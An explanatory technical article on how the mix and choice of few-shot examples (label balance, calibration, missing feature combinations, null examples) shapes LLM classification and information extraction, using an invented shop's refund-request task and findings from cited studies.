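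The averages could still hide shifts in individual tasks. If a model answers "yes" too often when the examples are balanced, a majority of "yes" examples would make this worse and a majority of "no" examples would make it better. Pooling the two could then show no change even if both had an effect. The direction of the imbalance seems to matter in at least one recent case. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether answers about videos were correct, and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples. It describes the resulting bias as directional rather than symmetric.

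The choice of examples can matter more than a moderately uneven split between positive and negative ones. Reif and Schwartz tried five sets of eight examples on each task with Llama-2 7B. Using the best set for each task would have given an average F1 of 0.565, and using the worst would have given 0.355. Sets that led to poor performance also tended to produce strong bias, with a correlation of −0.74 between F1 and RSD, a measure of bias.

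### Calibrating on the examples themselves

Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration brought little or no gain in performance on these later models and substantially increased the bias of the instruction-tuned ones. They suspect that instruction-tuned models rarely saw inputs like "N/A" during tuning, so their responses to such inputs don't reliably show how they treat ordinary text. Another method, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. It helped when the prompt had few examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models when the prompt had eight or more.

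Their alternative, leave-one-out calibration, uses the inputs already in the prompt. It removes one example, asks the model to label that example's input using the others, and records the probabilities. It repeats this for every example, because a model that could see an input's label in the prompt might simply copy it. The method then averages the probabilities within each label and takes the mean of those averages:

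p̂(y) = average over labels of (average of p(y | input i, the other examples) over the examples i with that label)

These values replace the "N/A" probabilities in contextual calibration. Suppose the shop's prompt has three positive and two negative examples. The model gives "refund request" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for the positives and 0.50 and 0.40 for the negatives. The group averages are 0.85 and 0.45, so the new cut-off is their mean, 0.65. A simple average over all five examples would give 0.69, which is too high because the prompt has more positives than negatives.

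With eight or sixteen examples, this method reduced bias and improved performance more than the two other calibration methods. It performed nearly as well as fine-tuning a small set of added weights and used much less computation. With four examples, it was often about as good as the next best calibration method. However, a considerable RSD remained. The method also has a weakness when a label has only one example, because removing that example leaves a one-sided prompt.

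### Label counts as evidence

If someone drew the examples at random from the inbox, three refund requests out of four would suggest that such requests are common, and a rational learner should take this into account. He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, worked out what such a learner would do under some simplifying assumptions. Each input is a point in space, and the inputs with a given label form a bell-shaped cloud. From its training, the learner has a rough idea of where the two clouds lie, but it initially considers every share of positives equally likely. The examples are independent of one another. Under these assumptions, the odds that a new input x is positive are

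odds = (number of positives + 1) / (number of negatives + 1) × N(x)

where N(x) is how many times better x fits the positive cloud than the negative one. The table shows the effect of the label counts on an input that fits the negative cloud three times better, so that N(x) = 1/3:

| Positive and negative examples | Factor from the counts | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.0 | 25% |
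| 5 and 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 6 and 2 | 2.3 | 44% |
| 7 and 1 | 4.0 | 57% |
| 8 and 0 | 9.0 | 75% |

The answer changes only at seven to one, much like the pattern that Reif and Schwartz observed. A more ambiguous input would change earlier.

The table holds N(x) fixed, but the number of examples of each label also affects how well the learner can locate each cloud. It estimates a cloud's centre by combining what it knew from training with the examples of that label. If a cloud is as wide as the initial uncertainty about its centre, n examples get a weight of n/(n + 1), which is 80% for four examples and 50% for one. An uneven prompt can therefore move the threshold and also reduce discrimination, because the learner may estimate the rarer label's centre poorly.

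He and colleagues proved that, in their model, the learner's accuracy on positive inputs falls to zero as positives become a vanishing share of a growing set of examples. They recommend balanced examples for tasks such as fraud detection, in which one label is rare. But the learner's behavior is reasonable if the target really is that rare and both kinds of error are equally harmful. An uneven prompt causes problems when its split doesn't match real use, or when missing a rare case is especially harmful.

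Real models showed the same tendency. With fifty SST-2 examples, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B became more accurate on positive sentences and less accurate on negative ones as the share of positive examples rose.

The effect can reverse if the model has learned that labels balance out. He et al. trained a small transformer on sequences in which exactly half of the labels were positive. When they gave it only positive examples, it firmly predicted "negative", because a negative would bring the sequence closer to an even split. Language models don't normally learn from such regular sequences, so the result mainly shows that a model's response to label counts depends on its training.

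Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, found that adding an example shifted the predictions of Qwen2.5 models (2024) away from that example's label on average, the reverse of the recency bias in GPT-3. This shift faded as the number of examples grew from three to twenty.

They also found that the influence of an example depends on how surprising its label is to the model. They measured this "surprise" as −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label just before seeing it. If p is 0.9, the surprise is 0.11, and if p is 0.1, it is 2.30. The more surprising a positive example was, the more it raised the model's general inclination to answer "positive", and surprising negative examples did the same for "negative". Two prompts with the same label balance can therefore have quite different effects on the threshold.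 For example, a message that the model would have wrongly labelled "refund request" should push its answers towards "none" more than the question about the green lamp does.

Surprise Calibration, the method they built on this finding, feeds the surprise of each example into a small neural network trained on labelled data to adjust the probability of each label. They tested it on eight datasets, giving the model three examples for each input, chosen by how many words they shared with that input. Average accuracy rose from 74.1% to 78.7% for the 3B model and from 77.4% to 81.0% for the 7B model. Contextual calibration, repeated for every input, lowered the 3B model's average by 1.3 points and raised the 7B model's by 0.8.

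Choosing different examples for each input also biases each answer differently. If one customer's message comes with three positive examples and another's with three negative ones, the model's probabilities for the two messages aren't directly comparable. Calibration that removes these differences can change which message ranks higher, so it could improve discrimination, which it can't do for a fixed two-label prompt. Tan and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from better discrimination. Their method also needs labelled training data, which a shop with a handful of examples may not have.

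### Threshold or discrimination?

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured discrimination separately from the threshold. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Laubrock calculated d′ from their probabilities:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Here AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text. It depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the cut-off doesn't change it. A d′ of zero means chance performance, and a negative value means the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts.

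Laubrock then placed 2, 8 or 16 labelled examples before each text, always half written by humans and half by AI. Two examples hardly helped. Sixteen reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and in 4 of 6 on summaries of textbook chapters. On the chat messages, d′ rose from −0.21 to 0.48 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and from −0.68 to 0.15 for the base version of Qwen3 8B. Their post-trained versions, which had further training to act as assistants, also improved but stayed below zero.

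The gains can't come from a threshold shift alone. According to Laubrock, the examples show which features of a text go with which label. For instance, many post-trained models took long words as a sign of AI writing, although other features marked the AI messages in this set. Examples of both labels could correct such a mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether an uneven split would work as well, or how much the human and the AI examples each contributed.

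Telling models how common each label is had a different effect. Laubrock told the models, without giving examples, that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The higher figure moved the threshold towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the threshold didn't move because the model gave almost every text the same answer with either figure. The average change in d′ was small (0.14), with no consistent direction.

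The models often shifted their thresholds by the wrong amount. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, so an ideal observer would multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. Base models multiplied them by only 1.2 to 4. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000, partly because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general. Naming the share of human texts first roughly halved the log-odds shift for post-trained Gemma 3 4B. A shop that writes "one message in five is a refund request" into its instruction can expect the threshold to move in the right direction, but too far or not far enough.

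It is unclear how the split affects discrimination, because Laubrock kept the split fixed while varying the number of examples, and Reif and Schwartz varied the split but didn't report d′. A shop can test this on its own messages by running the same few hundred labelled ones through two prompts with different splits and comparing both the errors and the AUC. If recall and false positives change but the AUC stays the same, the new split has only moved the model's threshold for a positive answer.

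### Equal shares or real shares?

A threshold shift is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the errors it adds. In the earlier example with 1,000 messages, the shift avoided 60 false positives but made the model miss 36 more of the 200 refund requests, so it helps only if a missed request does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a false positive. A missed request may mean an angry customer, while a false positive may take a few seconds of an employee's time. In that case, the shop is better off without the shift.

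The shift is easier to justify if refund requests are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 messages were requests and the error rates stayed the same, the shift would avoid about 74 false positives and miss fewer than four additional requests. It would then be worthwhile unless a missed request did more than 20 times as much harm as a false positive.

These figures seem to support matching the examples to the real shares, since a prompt with mostly negative examples should make the model less likely to report a rare target. But matching is difficult in a short prompt. If a fifth of all messages contain a refund request, eight messages drawn at random include none 17% of the time and at most one about half the time. Reif and Schwartz saw performance drop at these splits. If the real share is 2%, about 85% of such prompts would contain no refund request.

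Equal shares of positive and negative examples guarantee several examples of the rare case, but they may lead the model to treat that case as common. If the model's probabilities are available, the shop can correct for this by keeping the balanced prompt and choosing the cut-off that gives the lowest total cost of errors on a labelled sample with realistic shares. This is safer than calibrating to equal probabilities, which ignores both the real shares and the costs. If the model returns only text, the shop can instead test prompts with different splits on the same sample and compare the cost of their errors.

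*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026) also tested balanced examples on a task in which the target is uncommon, using a language model to predict which borrowers would default on their credit. Randomly chosen balanced examples worked better than examples chosen for being especially difficult or especially typical. This favours random selection over those two methods, but doesn't by itself show that equal shares work better than the real proportions. A prompt with equal totals can also be uneven within a subgroup, for example if every message about a late delivery also asks for a refund.

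## What happens when some combinations of features are missing from the examples?

Suppose the shop writes a prompt with four refund requests and four other messages. Every refund request also complains about a late delivery, and none of the other messages mentions one. A model could learn to report a refund request whenever the customer asks for money back, or whenever the customer mentions a late delivery. Both rules label all eight examples correctly, and they would also correctly label eighty more chosen in the same way.

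The prompt has no example of a refund request without a late delivery, or of a late delivery without a refund request. The table shows how four possible rules, all of which fit the shop's eight examples, would label a message of each kind.

| Report a refund request if the message … | "The kettle leaks. Please refund me." | "My order was due last Friday and still isn't here. When will it come?" |
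|---|---|---|
| asks for money back | refund request | none |
| mentions a late delivery | none | refund request |
| does both | none | none |
| does either | refund request | refund request |

Adding either message with its correct label rules out "mentions a late delivery". Only the kettle message rules out "does both", and only the overdue order rules out "does either", so both messages are needed to identify the right rule.

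The wrong rule could cause many errors. In an invented batch of 1,000 messages, 60 of the 200 refund requests and 120 of the 800 other messages mention a late delivery. The late-delivery rule would find 60 requests, miss 140 and add 120 false positives, for a recall of 30% and a precision of 33%. The same rule would score 100% on a test set that the shop collected in the same way as its examples.

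### Which rule do models choose?

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts that lacked some combinations of features. Each prompt had eight examples labelled "1" and eight labelled "0", and in every example two features both matched the label. For instance, the "1" texts might be favourable film reviews and the "0" texts unfavourable restaurant reviews, so a model could sort them by sentiment or by subject. The 1,200 test texts came only from the missing combinations, such as favourable restaurant reviews, so every answer followed one feature and went against the other.

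In each pair, one feature was the dataset's label and the other was an alternative. The table gives the average share of answers that followed the dataset's label. A share of 50% means no overall preference, though a model that gave every text the same answer would also score 50%.

| Dataset's own label | Alternative features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | source, length, final punctuation, certain words, capitals | 89% | 97% |
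| Toxicity of a comment | group mentioned, length, capitals | 46% | 46% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | genre, length, negation, shared words | 32% | 66% |
| Answer to a yes/no question | question word, shared words, question structure, passage length | 38% | 73% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment. On the two tasks with paired texts, davinci, the original model, leaned towards the alternatives, while text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions, leaned towards the intended label. Whether a missing combination causes errors thus depends partly on whether the model already favours the intended rule.

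Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature. In one set-up, they replaced half of the sixteen examples with texts from the missing combinations, labelled according to that feature. In others, they kept the ambiguous examples but replaced "1" and "0" with meaningful labels such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, or added a one-line explanation to each example. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature instead of sentiment.

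| Alternative feature | Ambiguous prompt | Missing combinations added | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 49.5% |

Adding examples of the missing combinations worked almost perfectly when the feature was the subject of the review, but hardly at all when it was punctuation. In the punctuation case, text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment 98% of the time, even though eight of the sixteen examples contradicted the sentiment rule. The original davinci responded more to such examples, following punctuation in 26.9% of cases and length in 64.8%. Instructions did not help davinci on average, but they helped text-davinci-002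 about as much as the added examples did.

These results are mostly reassuring for the shop. Asking for money back is part of a message's meaning, and the label "refund request" names it, so a model would probably favour the right rule even if the examples were ambiguous. The model is more likely to favour the wrong rule with labels like "queue 1" and "queue 2", or with a target that has little to do with meaning, such as an order number in an outdated format.

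Both models in this study are long obsolete, but newer ones can also be slow to work out a rule from combinations of features. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 sort messages with six properties, such as requesting a payment or concerning travel. A message belonged in folder A if two particular properties had the right values, for example if it requested a payment and did not concern travel. There were 60 possible rules. The models gave a probability for folder A, and the error was the average squared difference between this probability and the truth (1 for A, 0 for B). Always answering 25% would give an expected error of about 0.19. After seeing 32 sorted messages, GPT-6 Sol still had an error of 0.078 without reasoning, compared with less than 0.0005 for an ideal learner. With a little reasoning, its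 error was 0.022 after only 20 messages.

A written note could replace many of these examples. One kind of note stated that messages in folder A must request a payment and that the other relevant property was whether they concern travel. Folder A could then hold either payment requests that concern travel or payment requests that don't. With two sorted messages in the prompt, such a note helped both models, when they reasoned, about as much as ten more messages would have. Only a message that requests a payment can show which rule is right, because all other messages go into folder B under both. When the prompt warned that the note had a 50% chance of being wrong, the note helped only about as much as three more messages. The properties in this experiment varied independently, so no combination was systematically missing. But a precise and reliable definition should also help when some combinations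 are missing, since it can rule out "mentions a late delivery" without more examples.

### Rules and similarity

A model could also label a new message without inferring a rule, by copying the label of the most similar examples. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts a method from cognitive psychology to tell these two strategies apart.

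Suppose that green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle labelled "fep". It then has to name a green circle. This is the partial exposure test, in which the learner has seen both colours and both shapes but not this combination. A learner that has picked up the colour rule answers "dax". A learner that goes by similarity faces a tie, because the green circle matches the "dax" in colour and one "fep" in shape.

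Without the purple circle among the examples, both learners would answer "dax", since the green circle would then have something in common only with the green diamond. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure a learner's reliance on similarity by how much its accuracy drops when the purple circle is added:

reliance on similarity = accuracy without the purple circle − accuracy with it

The same could happen to the shop. Its prompt might have two examples, a late parcel whose buyer wants a refund ("refund request") and the overdue order ("none"). The kettle message, a refund request without a late delivery, is the missing combination, and it resembles only the first example. The shop then adds the question about the green lamp, a clear negative example correctly labelled "none". Neither the lamp message nor the kettle message mentions a late delivery, so a model that counts this as a similarity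 becomes less likely to find the refund request in the kettle message.

The test assumes that a rule-based learner picks the simplest rule. The three objects also fit the rule "green and a diamond", under which a green circle is not a "dax". Some shops might want a rule like that, for instance if they refund late parcels automatically and handle all other requests by hand. The examples in a partial exposure test cannot show which rule is meant.

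Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that you can't tell from the correlation between a feature and the label which combinations are missing. If all of the refund requests in a prompt and half of the other examples mention a late delivery, the correlation is 0.58, and no example shows a refund request without a late delivery. If about 79% of the refund requests and 21% of the other examples mention one, the correlation is the same, but all four combinations occur. Counting the examples of each combination is safer.

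Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial exposure test on transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They first trained small transformers on artificial data, where each item was a string of numbers with two features. When the three known combinations were part of the training data, the networks labelled the fourth entirely by rule. When the same combinations appeared only in the context, as examples do in a prompt, the networks went entirely by similarity and split their answers evenly between the two candidate labels. They weren't simply guessing, because they did not choose a third label that also appeared in the context.

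Unlike the small networks, a language model with 70 billion parameters at least partly used a rule. Chan and colleagues gave it descriptions of coloured shapes with nonsense words as labels, and measured how often it followed colour or shape when neither was the better predictor. It followed each feature more often than this when the examples favoured that feature. The effect was weaker at 7 billion parameters and almost absent at 1 billion, where the model went by similarity, as the small networks did.

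Size alone doesn't seem to produce this change. Adding layers to the networks trained on artificial data did not make them more rule-based, but training them on sequences that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many such sequences and that only large models learn to exploit them. This remains a hypothesis because they could not vary the language models' training data.

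*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) offers further evidence that training matters. The researchers trained transformers to classify photographs of land birds and water birds from labelled examples in the context. In those examples, 90% of each class appeared against the matching background, land or water, and 10% against the other. Ordinary training draws the bird to be classified from the same skewed collection, so a network that relies on the background is usually right, and training does little to correct it. When the researchers kept the skewed examples but drew the birds to be classified equally from all four combinations of bird and background, the networks relied less on the background. This improvement didn't carry over to new tasks with misleading features unless training had covered a wide variety of such tasks,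 and even then it was fragile when the new task differed a lot from those in training.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that large models often generalise more flexibly from information in the context than from the same information learned in fine-tuning. But its tests involved reversing relations and drawing simple logical conclusions, so the result doesn't directly contradict what Chan and colleagues found in small networks.

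A model that is better at using rules can still pick up the wrong one. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), cites several studies in which larger models were more likely to exploit misleading patterns in a prompt's examples. The survey attributes this to larger models learning more from the examples in general, including links that the prompt's author didn't intend. If late deliveries and refund requests always appear together in the examples, a model that extracts a simple rule could base it on either one.

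### Concepts that accompany a label

Misleading links can involve a broad concept as well as a single word. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, using GPT-3.5 and reviews of shoes, films and restaurants. Each skewed prompt had eight examples. Four mentioned a concept such as food and had one sentiment, and the other four did not mention it and had the opposite sentiment, so two of the four combinations of concept and sentiment were missing. In the balanced prompts, both sentiments were equally common with and without the concept.

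To measure the resulting bias, they compared accuracy on reviews with and without the concept, separately for each sentiment. The same measure would work for the shop, as in this invented example:

| Accuracy on messages that … | mention a late delivery | don't mention one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain a refund request | 90% | 75% | +15 |
| contain no refund request | 85% | 95% | −10 |

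The bias is the first difference minus the second, 15 − (−10) = 25 percentage points. The model reports refund requests too often when a delivery is late and too rarely otherwise, as if it used a different cut-off for each group. Shifting the threshold equally for all messages would reduce the errors in one group but increase them in the other.

The skewed prompt moved the bias in the expected direction for most of the twelve concepts that Zhou and colleagues tested in reviews, but the changes were small. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 3.6 points with balanced prompts and 4.4 points with skewed ones. For the style of shoes, the bias was already 11.6 points with a balanced prompt and rose to 12.6 with a skewed one. Average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell slightly, from 76.8% to 76.4%.

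Balanced prompts thus left most of the bias in place. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the model itself, and it may well reflect associations from training, such as style being mentioned mainly in favourable reviews. Alternatively, favourable reviews that mention style might be easier to recognise as favourable, which the measure would also count as bias. In either case, the shop should not assume that four well-chosen combinations will make its model treat messages about late deliveries like all others.

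Training on skewed data can have a much stronger effect than putting skewed examples in a prompt. When Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on restaurant reviews in which everyone who mentioned the food was satisfied, its bias rose from −0.7 to 14.9 points. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used reviews from the same dataset and deleted two combinations, unfavourable reviews that mention the ambiance and favourable ones that don't. A model trained on the 4,038 remaining reviews learned to predict that any review mentioning the ambiance was favourable. Skewing the examples for ambiance in GPT-3.5's prompts did not increase the bias, which was 2.6 points with the balanced prompt and 2.2 with the skewed one. Eight examples may be too few to establish a strong link between a concept and a label, as Zhou and colleagues suspect.

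### Different shares in different groups

The effect was larger in a study of medical images. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether skin lesions were malignant and whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The researchers kept the number of examples constant and varied how common the condition was within each group of patients, defined by skin tone for the lesions and by sex for the X-rays.

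Most models picked up these differences. If the prompt showed more malignant lesions on dark skin than on light skin, the models also diagnosed malignancy more often on dark skin. The gap between the groups reached 30 percentage points for skin lesions and about 10 for X-rays. Xu and colleagues think the gap was larger for skin lesions because a model can't apply a different rate to a group it doesn't recognise, and the models recognised skin tone in a photograph much better than a patient's sex in an X-ray. If so, models that get better at recognising groups would also become more sensitive to differences in how often the condition appears in each group's examples.

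Balancing the examples, with equal shares in both groups, did not guarantee equal treatment. Without examples, GPT-4o diagnosed malignancy about equally often in both groups. With balanced examples, it did so roughly 10 percentage points more often on dark skin. Without examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a gap of about 20 points in the same direction, and balanced examples reduced it only modestly. The skin test had 104 images, half from each group, so a gap of 10 points is about five images.

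Unexpectedly, GPT-4o's F1 for malignant lesions rose for dark skin and fell for light skin as the number of examples grew, whether the examples came from patients with dark skin, light skin or both. Results for a neglected group may therefore improve for some reason other than the addition of examples from that group. Xu and colleagues don't know the cause and advise developers to check performance separately for each group.

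In the shop's original prompt, half the messages are refund requests, including all of those about late deliveries and none of the others. A model that learns separate rates for the two groups would follow the late-delivery rule without treating lateness as part of the definition of a refund request. Some difference in rates may be justified, since customers whose parcels are late probably ask for refunds more often. In the invented batch of 1,000 messages, a third of those about late deliveries contain a refund request, compared with 17% of the rest. That gives a model some reason to lean towards "refund request" for late parcels, but far less than the prompt does.

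### Can balancing go too far?

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing a dataset too little leaves misleading patterns in it, and balancing it too much removes what a model is meant to learn. The paper illustrates the first problem with four short reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good".

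One could also balance the pairs, so that "very good" is negative as often as it is positive, but this would remove the only remaining information about the label. In general, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is equally common with every label, a model cannot learn the task from the texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all misleading patterns and keeps enough of the useful ones.

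This dilemma is less serious for a short prompt whose author knows the target concept. The shop only needs to balance features that should not affect the label. If it shows each of the four combinations of refund request and late delivery once, late delivery appears equally often with both labels, while a request for a refund always has the label "refund request". The shop can cover all four combinations with correct labels. It would have to label messages like "The kettle leaks. Please refund me." as "none" half the time only if it also balanced the request itself.

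The first half of the argument does apply to prompts. Suppose that the shop also wants to make sure that an angry tone doesn't affect the label, and chooses these four examples:

| Asks for money back | Late delivery | Angry tone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | refund request |
| yes | no | no | refund request |
| no | yes | no | none |
| no | no | yes | none |

Late delivery and an angry tone each occur once with each label, so neither predicts the label by itself. Together they predict it perfectly, because the label is "refund request" whenever a message has both features or neither. A model is unlikely to use this rule, because it has the same form as the parity rules that small transformers failed to learn, and checking for a request for money back is much simpler. Ruling out the two-feature rule completely would take at least one example from the four missing combinations.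 A short prompt can't cover every combination of many features, so its examples have to focus on those that a model is most likely to confuse with the target.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether balancing is desirable at all. Texts often leave out part of what readers need to know, and readers use common associations to help fill the gap. A customer who writes "Three weeks now. I've had enough, sort this out" may or may not want a refund, and knowing how often late deliveries lead to refund requests would help a model make a reasonable guess. A balanced prompt leaves out this information. Xu and colleagues recommend the opposite, which is to match the share of each label within each group to its share in real use. In the invented batch, that would mean one refund request for every two other messages about late deliveries, and one for every five or so other messages among the rest.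 Both approaches include all four combinations, but the matched version needs at least about nine examples to do so.

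## Do examples with nothing to extract stop false extractions?

A shop may want to extract details from its messages as well as sort them. Named entity recognition means finding every stretch of text that names a thing of a given type, such as a product. Relation extraction means deciding whether two things in a text are related in a given way, for example as a product and its fault. In "The kettle leaks, but the toaster works", the products are "kettle" and "toaster", and the fault "leaks" belongs only to the kettle.

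In both tasks, most inputs may contain nothing to extract. Many messages name no product. For relations, a model often has to judge every pair of items, and six items make fifteen pairs, most of them unrelated. *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports 3.0 candidates labelled "none" for each one with a real label in a relation dataset, 5.9 in a named-entity dataset and 38.2 in an event dataset. At a ratio of 38.2, a model that finds every event but also flags one in twenty of the empty candidates makes 1.9 false extractions for each correct one, a precision of 34%. At 3.0, the same model would have a precision of 87%.

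Ma and colleagues found that the language models of the time strongly tended to make such false reports. An obvious remedy is to add null examples, which are negative examples with a null output, to show the model that it may report nothing. In the most direct test, adding a null example made the model report less on every kind of input.

### A second null example

In *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues (2022) tested the original GPT-3 (2020) on medical research texts. One task was to list the diseases in a sentence, and up to half of the sentences mentioned none. Earlier work had avoided such cases. For example, Zhao and colleagues removed every input without a target from one of the extraction tasks in their paper on calibration.

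For each sentence, the researchers picked up to ten similar examples from a pool of 100. GPT-3 found 35.0% of the diseases, while RoBERTa-large, a model about one five-hundredth of its size, found 68.7% after training on the same 100 examples. When the researchers removed all disease-free sentences from the data, GPT-3's recall rose to 59.3% and RoBERTa-large's to 72.9%.

A sentence without diseases contains nothing to miss, so dropping it from the test can't change recall. GPT-3's gain in recall must have come from the examples in its prompts. Either the null examples had made it report too few diseases, or the sentences that replaced them contained more useful disease names.

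A smaller experiment isolated the effect of null examples. The researchers gave GPT-3 a fixed prompt with two examples, one with a disease and one without, and recorded the probability of a null output for each sentence in the training set. They then added a randomly chosen null example and measured again. The table shows the averages over three such prompts. The last two columns convert these averages to odds, p/(1 − p), and log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

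| Sentences | One null example | Two null examples | Odds multiplied by | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without a disease | 19.4% | 49.1% | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| with a disease | 15.8% | 40.9% | 3.7 | 1.31 |

A pure threshold shift adds the same amount to the log-odds of every input. If the log-odds of a null output had risen by 1.39 for both groups, the average rate of null outputs for sentences with a disease would have reached 42.9%, only 2 points above the measured value. Almost the whole effect was therefore a threshold shift. GPT-3 could barely tell the two groups apart to begin with, and the extra example hardly helped. The odds of a null output were about 1.3 times as high for disease-free sentences as for sentences with a disease before the example was added, and 1.4 times as high afterward.

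Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from the raw percentages. They suspect that GPT-3 didn't work out that it should list a disease only if the sentence contains one. However, if models copy labels from similar examples, as Yu and Ananiadou's analysis of attention heads suggests, the results may have changed much more for some sentences than for others, which an average wouldn't show.

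The shift was also larger than the label counts justify. In the idealised learner that He and colleagues described, adding a second negative example to one negative and one positive multiplies the odds of "negative" by 1.5. In GPT-3, those odds rose by a factor of about 4. If the new example came last in the prompt, recency bias may explain some of the excess.

The benefit depends on how many inputs are empty, as with any threshold shift. If 500 of 1,000 sentences mentioned a disease, the second null example would add about 149 correct null outputs and 126 wrong ones at the rates in the table. If only 200 did, it would add about 238 correct null outputs and 50 wrong ones.

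### Why the same model rarely answered "none" for relations

GPT-3 made the opposite error in the relation task. It had to label each pair of drugs in a sentence as one of four types of interaction or "none". Most pairs in the test data had no interaction, but GPT-3 rarely chose "none". It found 48.6% of the interactions with a precision of 9.6%, so about nine out of ten interactions it reported were wrong.

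The mix of examples probably contributed. The researchers spread the 100 examples for this task evenly over the five labels, so only about one in five was a null example, and each prompt had room for at most five examples. Majority-label bias would then favour the labels that report an interaction. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues don't make this connection, but their results for RoBERTa-large fit it. After training on the same balanced examples, that model also reported too many interactions, with 77.9% recall and 25.5% precision. Contextual calibration, which the researchers applied to GPT-3 here, can't fully correct this because it is designed to make the labels equally probable.

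The paper offers a different explanation, that unrelated pairs are harder to recognise. A sentence describing an interaction often contains an obvious cue, such as "anorectic effect", but a sentence about two unrelated drugs may contain misleading ones. One test sentence listed several drugs that inhibit the same enzyme and said they would probably "behave similarly". The correct label was "none", because the two drugs being classified were only items in that list. The researchers masked parts of the sentence to see which words affected each model's answer. RoBERTa-large relied on the phrase that introduced the list and answered correctly, while GPT-3 relied on the remark about similar behaviour and reported an interaction.

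The wording of the task may matter too. One of the study's prompts is worded to ask how the two drugs interact, which assumes that they do. The question "Which product is faulty?" has the same problem if the shop's customers mostly write about products that work.

### Verification and retrieval

Later versions of GPT-3 also extracted things that weren't there. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-NER*, had text-davinci-003 copy each sentence and put markers around the entities of one type, so a null output was an unchanged copy. Each type had its own prompt, so a sentence that named only a person needed a null output from the prompts for locations and organisations. In one case, the only example in the prompt had "Columbus" marked as a city, and the model marked "Hendrix" as a location in a headline about the sale of a rare Hendrix song.

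That prompt had no null example, but a prompt with only null examples caused a different problem. The researchers often chose examples by similarity to the input, and a sentence without entities tends to resemble other sentences without entities. In one such prompt, two examples about sport had no organisation to mark, so each output copied its input unchanged. The model then labelled "Japan" as an organisation in "Japan get lucky win", using a format it made up. The two null examples didn't prevent the false extraction, and they couldn't show the model how to mark an entity. With only two or four examples per prompt, choosing by similarity worked worse than choosing at random.

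Wang and colleagues tried to remove false reports with a second prompt. For each extracted entity, it asked the model whether the word really was, for example, a location, and included examples with the answers "yes" and "no". On CoNLL2003, a standard set of news texts, this improved the best version of the method only slightly:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 77.0% | 68.7% | 72.6% |
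| Examples with similar entities | 88.5% | 91.4% | 90.0% |
| Similar entities and verification | 89.8% | 92.1% | 90.9% |

Verification reduced false reports from about 11.8 to 10.5 per 100 real entities. Recall also rose slightly, even though a step that only rejects entities can't find new ones, so some of the small improvement may have another cause.

Choosing better examples helped far more than verification. It also reduced the number of missed entities, which get less discussion in the paper. With random examples, the model missed about 31 of every 100 entities and made about 20 false reports. Examples with similar entities reduced these figures to about 9 and 12.

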